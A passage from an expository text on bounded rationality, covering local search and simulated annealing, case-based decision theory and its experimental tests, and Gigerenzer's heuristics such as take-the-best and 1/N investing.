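In the most rugged case, K is N − 1, so every contribution depends on every decision. Changing a single decision then replaces all the contributions, and the new option's value has nothing to do with the old one's. An option has N neighbours, one for each decision the agent could change, and it is a local optimum if it is better than all of them. Since each of these N + 1 options is equally likely to be the best of the group, the chance is 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N options, so

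expected number of local optima = 2^N / (N + 1)

| Decisions | Options | Expected local optima |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 93 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 50,000 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 27 billion |

Many of these local optima are mediocre. With ten decisions, their average value is about 0.65, while the best option is worth nearly 0.8. With a hundred decisions, the average local optimum is worth only about 0.57, not much more than the 0.5 an agent could expect from a random option.

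Many practical problems are much less rugged than this. A dispatcher planning a tour of fifty cities can try to shorten it by removing two roads and reconnecting the pieces the other way. The new tour shares forty-eight of its fifty roads with the old one, so a good tour usually has other good tours as neighbours. The dispatcher has only 1,175 such changes to check at each step, and making changes that shorten the tour until none are left often produces a tour within about 10% of the shortest.

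### Escaping from a local optimum

An agent could consider changing several decisions at once. The café owner would find the better plan by considering two changes together. But with forty decisions there are 40 single changes, 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, so the agent soon has too many combinations to check.

A second remedy is to start again from a random option, repeat the local search, and keep the best result. This suits a satisficer, who can stop as soon as one search ends above the threshold. But restarts don't help find the best option in the most rugged NK problems. There, the options the agent has seen give no information about the rest, so no method finds the best one faster, on average, than checking the options in an arbitrary order.

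The agent can also accept some changes for the worse. In simulated annealing, which takes its name from the slow cooling of metal, the agent always accepts an improvement, and accepts a loss with probability

e^(−loss / T)

where T is a "temperature" that starts high and gradually falls. Suppose a planner uses this method on a computer model of the café. At a temperature of 30, the planner accepts a fall from $100 to $70 a day 37% of the time, and from there can reach the plan that makes $150. Leaving that plan again would mean accepting a fall of at least $80, which happens only 7% of the time. At a temperature of 5 the chances are about one in 400 and one in nine million, so the planner is likely to stay with the better plan once the temperature has fallen.

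Gilboa and Schmeidler compare annealing with their theorem. In the theorem, a realistic threshold leads the agent to the best of the acts it has tried often, which is a kind of local optimum, and occasional ambition provides the noise that gets it out. Bruce Hajek proved in 1988 that annealing finds the best option in the long run only if the temperature falls slowly enough. For the café, the temperature could be 30/ln(k + 1) at step k, which gives a probability of 1/(k + 1) of accepting a $30 loss. The planner accepts such losses less and less often but never stops, and the fishing crew's bursts of ambition follow a similar pattern.

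Cooling this slowly can take longer than listing all the options, so people cool faster and accept that they may miss the best one. They can make many attempts because a computer can test a million plans for a café without anyone opening a real one. An owner who experiments with a real café loses $30 each day it serves lunch without a cook, and may have to wait weeks to tell whether poor results come from the plan or from an unusually bad month. Some experiments, such as selling the building, can't be undone.

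## Reusing past cases

A café owner who can't afford to experiment can start from past results, from their own café or other people's. Gilboa and Schmeidler built a general theory of choice on this idea in *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995). A case is a record of a past problem, the act chosen and the result. The fishing crew's running score is the theory's simplest version, in which every past problem is the same as the present one.

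### Scoring acts by similarity

In the full version, the agent rates how similar each past problem is to the present one, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then gives each act a score:

score = sum of similarity × (payoff − H) over every past case in which somebody used the act

As before, H is the threshold, an untried act scores zero, and the highest score wins.

Suppose the café owner opens a branch in another town and has to decide what to serve for lunch. The owner knows three cafés that have served sandwiches. One is very like the new branch, with a similarity of 0.9, and made a weekly profit of 6, in hundreds of dollars. The other two have similarities of 0.5 and 0.2 and made 4 and 10. A fourth café, with a similarity of 0.8, served soup and made 7. None of the four has served curry.

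| Threshold | Sandwiches | Soup | Curry | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 | 5.6 | 0 | Sandwiches |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0 | Soup |
| 8 | −3.4 | −0.8 | 0 | Curry |

With a threshold of zero, every profitable case counts in favour of a dish, so the owner chooses sandwiches, largely because more cafés have served them. With a threshold of 5, the café that made a profit of only 4 counts against sandwiches, and soup scores slightly higher. With a threshold of 8, neither familiar dish is good enough, so the owner tries curry despite knowing nothing about it. The owner switches from sandwiches to soup at a threshold of 4.75 and from soup to curry at 7.

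The owner doesn't have to list what might happen in the new town or estimate how likely it is. Gilboa and Schmeidler were thinking of novel problems where people find this hard, and they think most government decisions are of this kind. The cases can come from other people's experience, and they can be hypothetical if the decision-maker has a view about what would have happened.

The work depends on the number of cases, not the number of options. An agent that remembers 200 cases has 200 multiplications to do, whether it has ten options or 10^24. Untried options all score zero, so the agent ignores them until every familiar option scores lower. It then has to pick an untried option arbitrarily, and this random search works only if good options are common.

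### Averages and similar acts

In another version of the theory, the agent averages the payoffs for each act, dividing each similarity by the total similarity of all the cases for that act so that the weights add up to 1. Sandwiches then have an average payoff of about 5.9 and soup has 7, so the owner chooses soup at any threshold below 7. Sandwiches no longer have an advantage from being common, but the averages don't show how much evidence there is. If only one café had ever served a dish, that café's result would get a weight of 1 even if its similarity to the new branch were 0.01.

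Neither version helps an agent choose among untried acts. *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) gives the example of a woman looking for a house. She has never lived in any of the houses for sale, but one is in a neighbourhood where she used to own a home. The original theory gives that house a score of zero, the same as a house in a neighbourhood she has never seen. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore let similarity depend on the act as well as the problem, so that a past case can affect the score of any act similar to the one taken then. Sometimes only the combination of problem and act matters. For example, driving on the left in New York is like driving on the right in London because both are on the wrong side of the road.

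Similarity between acts guides the choice of which untried option to try next. Suppose the café owner is also considering stew, which nobody has tried. Stew at the new branch has a similarity of 0.6 to soup at the fourth café and no similarity to sandwiches. With a threshold of 5, stew scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so it is the most promising untried dish. With a threshold of 8, it scores −0.6, and the owner does better to try curry, which is unlike anything that has disappointed.

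Similarity between acts can also mislead the search. The fishing crew was certain to end up choosing the best place almost every day if its threshold was realistic but occasionally ambitious. In *Case-based learning with different similarity functions*, Guerdjikova (2008) proves that this result does not hold in general when acts are similar to one another. If similarity is a concave function of the difference between two acts, the agent ends up choosing only acts at the extremes of the range.

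A simple example with a fixed threshold shows how this can happen. Suppose the owner can charge anything from $5 to $15 for lunch, and the similarity of two prices is 1 minus a tenth of the difference between them. The owner tries the best price, $9, but the threshold is so high that even this falls short by 1. That failure counts most heavily against prices near $9, so the owner next tries $15, which falls short by 3. The two failures now count least against $5, but that falls short by 3 as well. The scores are then −3.4 for $15, −3.6 for $5 and −4.0 for $9. The owner goes back to $15 and alternates between the two extremes from then on, never returning to $9 because each failure at either end also counts against it.

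Guerdjikova shows that the agent can come as close as it likes to the best act if the similarity function is convex enough and the agent changes how it adjusts its threshold. With such a function, similarity drops steeply as soon as two acts differ, so the agent would learn little about $9 from a failure at $15.

### Reusing a whole plan

An agent can also store a whole plan as a case. In 1994 the computer scientists Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza described case-based reasoning as a cycle of four steps. The agent retrieves a similar case, adapts the old solution to the new problem, tests the result and corrects any faults, and stores the solution.

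Suppose a teacher has to take forty pupils to a museum and finds last year's plan for thirty. The teacher orders a larger bus, learns that the museum can't take forty in the morning, moves the visit to the afternoon, and files the new plan. If the plan contains thirty decisions with two options each, there are about a billion possible plans, but a teacher who reconsiders only five of the decisions has just thirty-two possible plans to compare.

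Adapting an old plan doesn't always save work. In 1995 Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler found that, in the worst case, adapting a plan has no provable advantage over making a new one. A small change in the problem can make the old plan useless. For example, a traveller who planned to cross a bay by ferry needs a new route overland if the ferry stops running. Adapting can even be harder than starting again if the agent must keep as much of the old plan as possible, because it then has to work out how much it can keep.

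Nebel and Koehler also found that retrieving a suitable plan can be a serious bottleneck. Suppose an old plan delivers ten parcels and the new problem also has ten. There are 3.6 million ways to match the new parcels with the old ones, and the plan may work for only a few of those matchings.

The travelling salesman problem shows why adapting a plan can be intractable. Suppose a dispatcher has the shortest tour of fifty addresses and must add one more. If a polynomial-time method could always update the shortest tour after one addition, the dispatcher could start with three addresses, add the rest one at a time, and find the shortest tour of any number of addresses in polynomial time. No such method exists unless P = NP.

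A good enough tour is much easier to find. Suppose the old tour is the shortest for its fifty customers, at 570 kilometres, and the new customer is 7 kilometres from the nearest address on it. Driving there and back brings the tour to 584 kilometres. The shortest new tour can't be less than 570 kilometres, because leaving out the new customer would then give a tour of the original fifty that was shorter than the old one. The adapted tour is therefore within 2.5% of the shortest. But the detours add up, and a dispatcher who has added thirty customers this way should probably plan the tour afresh.

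### What chess experts recognise

Simon's chess player could manage by examining fewer than 100 lines of play only because he knew which moves to consider. In 1973 Simon and the psychologist William Chase investigated this knowledge by showing positions from real games to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds at a time. They then asked them to set up each position from memory. Out of about twenty-five pieces, the master placed about sixteen correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the others.

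The master evidently recognised groups of pieces that often occur together, rather than having a better memory for everything. The experiment had only three players. Later studies with more players confirmed the main result, but found that masters keep a small advantage even with random positions. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such groups of pieces.

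In Simon's account, a player who recognises a pattern recalls the moves that usually go with it, then looks ahead to check whether they work in the present position. This resembles the retrieving and testing in Aamodt and Plaza's cycle. A pattern covers only part of the board, so a player can use it in a position that nobody has reached before. A stock of patterns can therefore be useful even though the game has far more positions than anyone could remember.

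Recognition can also end a search too early. In 2008 Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong chess players a position with a well-known way to force checkmate in five moves and a less familiar way to do it in three, and asked them for the quickest win. Many players found the familiar solution and said they were looking for a faster one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. That solution would have been good enough for a satisficer who only wanted to win.

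### Experiments on case-based choice

Unlike chess players, who have years of practice, participants in most tests of case-based decision theory face unfamiliar problems and are given the cases. In *An Experiment on Case-Based Decision Making*, Grosskopf, Sarin and Watson (2015) asked 133 students to run a monopoly in thirty unrelated markets. In each market, they could produce 50, 100, 150 or 200 units. They saw one past case for each production level, with the profit and five market conditions such as wind, humidity and traffic. Symbols stood for the conditions, so students could see whether two markets matched but not which was windier.

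Grosskopf and colleagues measured similarity as the share of the five conditions that matched. In one market, producing 100 units had earned a profit of 3,880 in a case with three matches, and producing 150 units had earned 5,580 in a case with one. Multiplying profit by similarity gives 2,328 and 1,116, so 100 units is the better choice under the theory with a threshold of zero. Someone who copied the most profitable case would produce 150.

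Some students learned their profits after every market and others only at the end. For those who knew the current market's conditions, the table shows how many students each rule described well. Random guessing would match an average of 7.5 of thirty choices.

| Rule | When students saw profits | Over 7 choices correct | Over 15 | Over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-based | At the end | 97% | 39% | 18% |
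| Copy the highest profit | At the end | 61% | 9% | 6% |
| Case-based | After each market | 79% | 26% | 15% |
| Copy the highest profit | After each market | 87% | 21% | 10% |

The theory was clearly the better predictor when students saw their profits at the end, but not when they saw them after each market. The comparison also tests the averaged version of the theory, because each level of production appeared in only one case, so an agent using averages would also copy the level with the highest profit.

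These results are good evidence that many students paid attention to similarity, but weaker evidence that they weighed it against profit as the formula requires. A student who copied the most similar profitable case, and used profit only to break ties, would have made the choice the theory predicts in all but three markets. The experiment also provides little evidence about thresholds. When Grosskopf and colleagues set the threshold at the average profit of the four cases, the theory predicted at most two-thirds of any informed student's choices.

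Pape and Kurtz (2013), in *Evaluating Case-based Decision Theory*, estimated a threshold. They wrote a program that follows the theory and compared it with people in earlier experiments. Those people had sorted eight objects into two groups and learned after each attempt whether they were right. In one experiment, the objects differed in shape, colour and size. The easiest sorting rule depended on one of these features, and the hardest on all three.

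Roughly the same rules were difficult for the program as for people. With a perfect memory, it learned much too quickly to match people, so Pape and Kurtz made it forget some of its cases each time it chose. With correct answers scored as 1 and mistakes as 0, the program matched people best at a threshold of 0.80 for one set of data and 0.85 for another. This implies that people were aiming to be right 80 to 85% of the time. At a threshold of 0.8, one mistake cancels out four successes when the program evaluates an answer.

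Nobody asked the participants what they were aiming for, so the estimate is only as accurate as the program's model of how they learned. ALCOVE, a psychological model that also relies on similarity to remembered examples, fitted both sets of data better than the program did. Its mean squared error was about a third as large as the program's for one set and three-fifths as large for the other. The program did worse when it used averages, because in some runs it put every object in the same group and never stopped.

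The theory has had some success with choices that involve other people. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Guilfoos and Pape (2016) found in *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory* that the theory can explain how overall cooperation changed during earlier experiments with this game.

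### When the chances are easy to work out

People might reason from cases only when they have nothing better to go on. *Colour-coded decisions* (Radoc, 2025) describes two experiments with simple lotteries that test this. Radoc and two colleagues ran the first in 2014 and published it in 2019. They showed 226 people a blue board and a yellow board, each with 100 covered boxes. On each board, either ten or thirty boxes were worth £20 and the rest were worth nothing. Participants learned the contents of five boxes on each board, then named the lowest price they would accept for the chance to open a random box on one of the boards.

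Some participants knew that the two boards had prizes in the same places. For them, finding a prize on either board should have raised the value of both equally, but someone who reasoned from cases would probably give more weight to prizes on the board they were pricing. The researchers found no significant sign of this.

Other participants knew that one board had ten prizes and the other thirty, so a prize on one board suggested that the other had fewer. They set prices badly, though not in the way we would expect from the theory. Their chance was worth about £5.78 on average if they had seen two prizes on their own board and none on the other, and about £2.23 if they had seen the reverse. Yet the median price was no higher in the first case. When the same people rated their chances of winning, their ratings did move in the right direction. The researchers suspect that working out a price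 as well was too much for them.

In the later study, 176 people watched ten draws from a bingo cage that contained balls worth £20 or nothing. Radoc labelled five of the draws blue and five yellow. Each participant then priced a blue or yellow ticket for another draw from the same cage. The colour had no effect on the chance of winning, but someone who reasoned from cases might ask more for the colour that had won more often. On average, participants asked £5.77 for the colour that had won less often and £4.66 for the one that had won more often. They seem to have felt that the unlucky colour was due for a win, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy.

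Radoc concludes that the theory does not apply in simple settings where the similarities are uninformative. This limit is not very surprising, because Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed the theory for problems where people can't list the possibilities, and those are easy to list for a bingo cage with two kinds of ball.

The theory may describe people's choices well even when those choices are poor. Radoc summarises a 2013 experiment by Ossadnik and colleagues in which participants knew neither the possible outcomes nor their probabilities. The theory explained their choices better than four rival rules. But participants who followed it earned less than those who followed some of the rivals, such as choosing the option whose worst possible result is best.

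### Whether similarity can be measured

The main objection to the theory is that it does not specify what makes two problems similar. A small change in the similarity ratings can reverse a choice. If the café owner had rated the fourth café at 0.6 instead of 0.8, soup would have scored 1.2 with a threshold of 5, and sandwiches would have won. An observer who can adjust the ratings after seeing a choice can explain almost anything, just as an economist can by adjusting the cost of searching. The theory would fit even the bingo results if a yellow draw were rated more similar to a blue ticket than a blue draw was, although nobody would have suggested that rating before seeing the results.

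Radoc mentions a related difficulty. Akihiko Matsui showed in 2000 that case-based decision theory and expected utility theory make the same predictions if the problem is fully specified and the similarities correspond to the agent's beliefs in the right way. It may then be impossible to tell from choices alone which theory is correct.

Gilboa and Schmeidler can reply that nobody observes probabilities directly either. Savage inferred them from an agent's choices, and one can infer similarities in the same way. In the 1997 paper's method, the agent states which act it would prefer under many hypothetical sets of results for its past cases. If these preferences satisfy five axioms, they determine an essentially unique measure of similarity.

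The most important axiom is additivity. If the agent would prefer soup to sandwiches given one set of past results, and also given another, it must prefer soup when the two sets of results are added together case by case. Gilboa and Schmeidler consider additivity sensible in some problems but concede that it fails in others, and they do not present it as a requirement of rationality.

Bleichrodt, Filko and colleagues (2017), in *Making case-based decision theory directly observable*, applied the idea to property prices in the Netherlands. Students chose between a bet on the price of houses in South Holland and a bet on the price of flats in North Brabant. Before each choice, they saw how much prices had risen in other provinces. The researchers varied one of these figures until a student had no preference between the bets. If an extra two percentage points on one figure shifts the choice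 as much as an extra four on another, the first figure has twice the weight. The researchers don't have to guess a formula for similarity with this method.

The students knew that some of the figures were invented but that the choice they would be paid for used real ones, so they had a reason to treat every set of figures as real. The bets paid a small fixed sum plus €10 for each percentage point that prices rose over the following month.

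The theory passed all but one of the tests. According to the theory, each case should add the same amount to a score whatever other cases the agent remembers. But in an experiment with 53 students, the influence of house prices in Limburg changed when the students also saw flat prices in Utrecht. This exception makes sense because house prices in neighbouring Limburg seem relevant to a bet on flats in North Brabant, but less so once the students have prices for other flats. A second experiment, with 23 students and cases that were easier to compare, produced no violations.

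Researchers can also estimate similarity from market data. Gayer, Gilboa and Lieberman (2004), in *Rule-Based and Case-Based Reasoning in Housing Prices*, developed a statistical method for this and compared it with one based on general rules, such as adding a fixed amount for each extra room. The data supported their expectation that comparisons with similar properties would be relatively better at explaining rents, and rules relatively better at explaining sale prices. According to Pape and Kurtz, the reasoning is that a buyer has to think about reselling, and a rule is easier to explain to the next buyer, while a tenant only has to like the flat.

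These methods answer the objection that the theory can't be tested, provided that researchers measure similarity in one set of choices and use it to predict another. They don't help an agent decide what it should treat as similar. Measuring the café owner's similarity judgements would show which cafés the owner considers alike, but the owner might focus on décor when the number of nearby offices matters far more.

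An agent can learn which features matter if it has enough cases. Pape and Kurtz's program could change the weights it gave to shape, colour and size as it learned, and it had to do this to match people who could easily tell these features apart. But their data covered 400 attempts to sort eight objects with three features. The café owner has only four cases, and the cafés differ in dozens of ways, including rent, customers and competitors. With so few cases, the owner has to judge similarity mostly by intuition, and a poor judgement can lead the owner to choose the wrong dish even when following the formula exactly.

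## Gigerenzer's heuristics programme

Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that someone with as little evidence as the café owner can often do well by looking at one or two features and ignoring the rest. Since the 1990s they have compared simple procedures of this kind, which they call heuristics, with more elaborate methods. Their examples include satisficing and the used-car dealers' pricing, but their best-known results concern predictions from a few clues.

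### A heuristic as three rules

Todd and Gigerenzer build a heuristic out of three rules. A search rule determines where and in what order the agent looks, a stopping rule determines when it stops, and a decision rule determines how it chooses from what it has found. In satisficing, for example, the stopping rule is to stop at the first option that meets a threshold, and the decision rule is to take that option. Once researchers have specified all three rules, they can run the heuristic as a computer program and test it against rivals. They can also change one rule and keep the others.

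Gigerenzer also took from Simon the idea that a procedure is good or bad only in relation to an environment. Simon compared the task's structure and the person's abilities to the two blades of a pair of scissors. His food-seeking organism, for example, did well only where food was common enough. Gigerenzer calls the fit between a decision procedure and its environment ecological rationality. Researchers judge it by results, such as profits or the share of correct predictions, whether or not the choices satisfy Savage's axioms.

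Experiments suggest that players catch a ball by following a rule simpler than calculating its path. When the ball is already high in the air, a player looks at it, starts running, and adjusts their speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant. This brings the player to where the ball comes down, without estimating its speed, its spin or the wind. The rule fails if the ball has only just left the bat, and the player must instead run so that the image of the ball rises at a constant rate. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, who wrote that a fielder behaves "as if he had solved a set of differential equations", which is much like Friedman's argument about the billiard player.

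### Heuristics as a source of error

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had already made the word "heuristic" famous in the 1970s, when they used heuristics to explain why people make mistakes. In one of their problems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, a taxi is in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the taxi was blue, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. The most common answer is that there is an 80% chance the taxi was blue. But out of 100 such accidents, about 15 would involve blue taxis, and the witness would call 12 of them blue. The other 85 would involve green taxis, and the witness would call 17 of those blue. The chance is therefore 12 in 29, or about 41%.

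Gigerenzer and Kahneman both claim Simon as their predecessor. Katsikopoulos and Lan (2011), in *Herbert Simon's spell on judgment and decision making*, quote Kahneman's remark that he and Tversky had explored a territory that Simon defined. They also cite Gigerenzer and Selten, who deny that Simon's bounded rationality meant irrationality. The two programmes differ mainly over the standard for judging people's reasoning. Kahneman and Tversky compared people's answers with the laws of logic and probability, and counted departures as errors. Gigerenzer agrees that heuristics are biased but argues that a biased procedure can predict better than an unbiased one.

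Gigerenzer and Brighton also complain that Kahneman and Tversky named their heuristics without specifying the steps. One of these heuristics is "representativeness", or judging by similarity. Psychologists have used it to explain why people expect a run of reds at roulette to end, and why they expect a basketball player's run of successful shots to continue. Researchers cannot use a label that fits both beliefs to predict which one people will have. Kahneman and Tversky replied that researchers could measure representativeness and did not need to define it in advance. That would be a good answer if researchers measured it before making predictions with it, as some have done with similarity in case-based decision theory. But the complaint does not make 80% the right answer to the taxi problem. If the taxi was a random one from the city's streets, anyone who bet at those odds would lose money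 on average.

### Take-the-best

The best-known heuristic in Gigerenzer's programme is take-the-best, a method for guessing which of two things ranks higher on some measure. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested it by asking which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Someone who doesn't know the populations can use cues, meaning facts that tend to go with a large population, such as having a football team in the top division. Each cue has a validity:

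validity = correct predictions / all predictions

A cue's validity is how often the city with the cue is larger, counting only pairs of cities that differ on the cue. When one city has a top football team and the other does not, the city with the team is larger 87% of the time, so this cue's validity is 87%.

The three rules of take-the-best are:

- Search through the cues from the most valid to the least valid.
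- Stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ.
- Choose the city that has the feature in question.

If the cities do not differ on any cue, the person guesses. The table shows five of the nine cues for four cities.

| Cue | Validity | Dortmund | Bremen | Duisburg | Hanover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once an exposition site | 91% | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Top football team | 87% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
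| On the Intercity rail line | 78% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State capital | 77% | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| One-letter licence plate | 75% | No | No | No | Yes |
| Population | | 599,055 | 551,219 | 535,447 | 513,010 |

Suppose someone is comparing Dortmund with Hanover. Both have been exposition sites, so the first cue does not distinguish them. Dortmund has a top football team and Hanover does not, so the person chooses Dortmund, which is correct. They never consider that Hanover is a state capital with a one-letter licence plate. Someone who counted the cues for each city, a method called tallying, would choose Hanover by four to three and be wrong.

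Take-the-best gives the right answer for four of the six pairs. It gives the wrong answer when Hanover is paired with Bremen or Duisburg, which are both larger but have never been exposition sites. The only cue with a higher validity than being an exposition site is being the national capital. That cue is right whenever it applies, but it applies to only 82 of the 3,403 pairs of large German cities.

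Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who recognised some of the 83 largest cities and knew some facts about them. Take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time on average. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the best cue weights, was right 65.7% of the time, although it used the cities' actual populations to set the weights. Take-the-best used an average of 5.9 pieces of information per pair of cities, while regression used all 20.

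The order of the cues made little difference. A version that used them in random order was still right 64.7% of the time. Recognition mattered more. Simulated people who recognised only one of the two cities always chose that one, which was right about 80% of the time. Two linear methods that allowed other cues to override recognition were right only about 62% of the time, and this gap disappeared when Gigerenzer and Goldstein made them follow the same recognition rule.

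Recognition can give an advantage to people who know less. Suppose someone has heard of half of the cities but knows nothing else about them. About half of all pairs then contain one familiar city and one unfamiliar one. The person gets about 80% of these pairs right by choosing the familiar city and guesses on the rest, which gives 65% overall. Someone who has heard of every city but knows nothing else about them can only guess, and is right half the time.

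### A tree for vulnerable banks

Take-the-best compares two options, whereas a fast-and-frugal tree classifies one option at a time. The tree is a short series of questions, each with a threshold, and at least one answer to each question classifies the option immediately. Artinger and colleagues describe a tree that David Aikman and colleagues developed for the Bank of England to identify banks at risk of failing.

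The regulator first checks the bank's leverage ratio, which compares its capital with its total assets. If the ratio is below 4.1%, the regulator classifies the bank as vulnerable and stops there. Otherwise the regulator checks a capital ratio based on the bank's market value, and then the ratio of its loans to its deposits. The regulator also classifies the bank as vulnerable if it fails either of these checks, and as sound if it passes all three.

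This tree has four end points, while a full tree with three yes-or-no questions would have eight, one for each combination of answers. With twenty questions, the numbers would be 21 and 1,048,576. A tree with fewer end points is easier to estimate from limited data.

A bank with a leverage ratio of 3.9% is classified as vulnerable no matter how good its other figures are. This rules out trade-offs, as the job seeker's separate thresholds for salary and commuting did. The strictness is easier to defend for banks, because missing one that is about to collapse usually costs far more than investigating a sound one. A regulator more worried about false alarms could rearrange the tree so that a good result on the first check is enough to clear a bank.

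When Aikman and colleagues set the thresholds statistically, the tree identified vulnerable banks better than a standard regression model. A tree that combined expert judgement with statistical thresholds did better than both. But the data came from before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, so the tests are weaker evidence about a crisis with different causes.

### How less information can predict better

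People usually defend heuristics by saying that they save effort at some cost in accuracy. Gigerenzer and Brighton make a bolder claim. They argue that a heuristic can be more accurate than a method that uses more information, even if information and computing are free. Their explanation relies on a standard result in statistics. When someone uses a method to make predictions from a sample of data, the average squared error is

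error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the truth and the method's average estimate over all the samples it might have used. Variance measures how much the estimates differ from one sample to another. Noise is variation in the outcome that no method could predict.

Suppose a café owner wants to predict how many customers will come each day from Monday to Friday. The true average is 98 a day from Monday to Thursday and 108 on Friday, with a standard deviation of 20. The owner can calculate a separate average for each day of the week or a single average for all five. The separate averages are unbiased, but each uses only a fifth of the data. The single average is biased, because it is about 2 too high for Monday to Thursday and 8 too low for Friday.

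| Weeks of records | Error with separate averages (bias² + variance) | Error with a single average (bias² + variance) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 + 100 = 100 | 16 + 20 = 36 |
| 20 | 0 + 20 = 20 | 16 + 4 = 20 |
| 100 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 16 + 0.8 = 16.8 |

Noise adds 400 to every total. With four weeks of records, the owner makes better predictions by ignoring the day of the week, even though the owner knows the day matters. With more than twenty weeks of records, ignoring the day makes the predictions worse.

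Someone who uses take-the-best ignores the overlap between cues. If most exposition sites also have top football teams, the football cue may be less useful once the person has checked for expositions. A more careful person could recalculate each cue's validity using only the pairs that the earlier cues did not separate. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that this version fit known data better but was worse at predicting the populations of new cities. The recalculated validities depend on fewer pairs, so they vary more from sample to sample.

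The formula applies to squared errors, while contests between heuristics usually count right and wrong answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bias and variance do not simply add up when every mistake counts equally. A highly variable estimate does no harm if it always leads to the right choice. The formula therefore explains well how a simpler method can win, but it does not determine the size of the advantage in these contests.

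### When one cue is enough

Sometimes the cues a person ignores could not have changed the answer. Suppose a linear rule gives each of two cities points for the cues it has and selects the city with more points. If four cues are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, a city that is ahead on the first cue cannot lose, because the other three are worth only 7 points together. Each later cue also outweighs all the cues after it, so the first cue on which the cities differ always decides the result.

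Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved the general version in 1999. If the weights w_1 to w_n are in the same order as the validities, take-the-best always agrees with the linear rule when, for every cue i before the last,

w_i > w_(i+1) + … + w_n

Weights of 6, 4, 3 and 1 break this condition, because the second and third cues together outweigh the first.

Take-the-best is the best possible rule under a similar condition. The cues must be independent of one another once the right answer is fixed, and the odds that each cue is right must be greater than the product of the odds for all the cues after it. The German cities do not meet this condition. The odds are about 10 to 1 for the exposition cue, 6.7 to 1 for the football cue and 3.5 to 1 for the Intercity cue. If the cues were independent, the football and Intercity cues together would give odds of nearly 24 to 1 and outweigh the exposition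 cue. Take-the-best must therefore do well with these cities for some other reason.

Conditions like these do not guarantee good predictions from a sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton created an artificial environment in which the cues were uncorrelated and their weights met Martignon and Hoffrage's condition. Take-the-best had no bias there, but it had higher variance than the version with recalculated validities and predicted less well. It predicted better than that version in a second artificial environment, where every cue was as closely related to the answer as possible. In both cases almost all the difference came from variance, which depends on the amount of data as well as on the environment.

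### Prediction contests

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) compared prediction methods on 20 sets of real data. One task was to predict which of two Chicago schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method to half the data and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Cues used on average | Right answers on known data | Right answers on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
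| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known data best but was the least accurate on new data. The differences were small, but Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

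Ordinary regression is fairly easy to beat when data are scarce. In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other machine-learning methods on the German cities. Take-the-best matched or beat them when learning from up to 40% of the cities, but did worse than them when learning from more. Brighton objected that the tests included cities the methods had already learned from, which favours methods that overfit. When Brighton tested them only on new cities, take-the-best beat the others at every sample size.

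The largest comparison is less favourable to heuristics. *Learning From Small Samples* (Simsek and Buckmann, 2015) used 63 real data sets and found that simple heuristics learn a great deal from only a few examples. Their advantage over more complex methods faded as the amount of data grew, as the advantage of the café's single average did. To see how a heuristic can learn quickly, suppose a cue has a validity of 75%, but a person doesn't know whether it goes with larger or smaller cities. If the person looks at three pairs that differ on the cue and follows the majority, they will get the direction right 84% of the time. With nine pairs, they will get it right 95% of the time.

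Investment is a harder test, because investors have strong reasons to develop good methods. In the 1950s the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to choose the mix of assets with the best balance of return and risk, and later won a Nobel Prize for it. But he divided his own retirement savings equally among the available funds, a rule called 1/N. His optimal method requires estimates of each asset's expected return, how much that return varies, and how it varies with the return of every other asset, which comes to 350 estimates for 25 assets.

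Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009) compared 1/N with 14 optimising methods on seven investment problems. Each optimising method used ten years of data to choose a portfolio for the next month, and the researchers repeated the test after moving the ten-year window forward by a month. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, 1/N ranked first on returns adjusted for the investor's dislike of risk, second on how little trading it required, and fifth on the Sharpe ratio, a common measure of return relative to volatility. None of the other methods was consistently better. DeMiguel and colleagues estimated that Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division among 25 assets. However, the 1/N rule does not help investors decide which assets to include.

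In their 2022 survey, Artinger and colleagues also praise a tallying rule that the historian Allan Lichtman uses to predict US presidential elections. Lichtman asks 13 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sitting president is running again, and predicts that the party in power will lose if six or more answers go against it. Artinger and colleagues credit the rule with getting every election from 1984 to 2020 right. In 2024 Lichtman used it to predict a win for Kamala Harris, but Donald Trump won.

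The earlier record was also less impressive than it seems. Lichtman predicted a win for Al Gore in 2000 and for Trump in 2016. Gore won only the popular vote and Trump won only the presidency, so both predictions are correct only if the standard changes between them. Some of the questions, such as whether a candidate is charismatic, also leave room for judgement. A handful of elections was never strong evidence for tallying, though one wrong forecast does not discredit it either.

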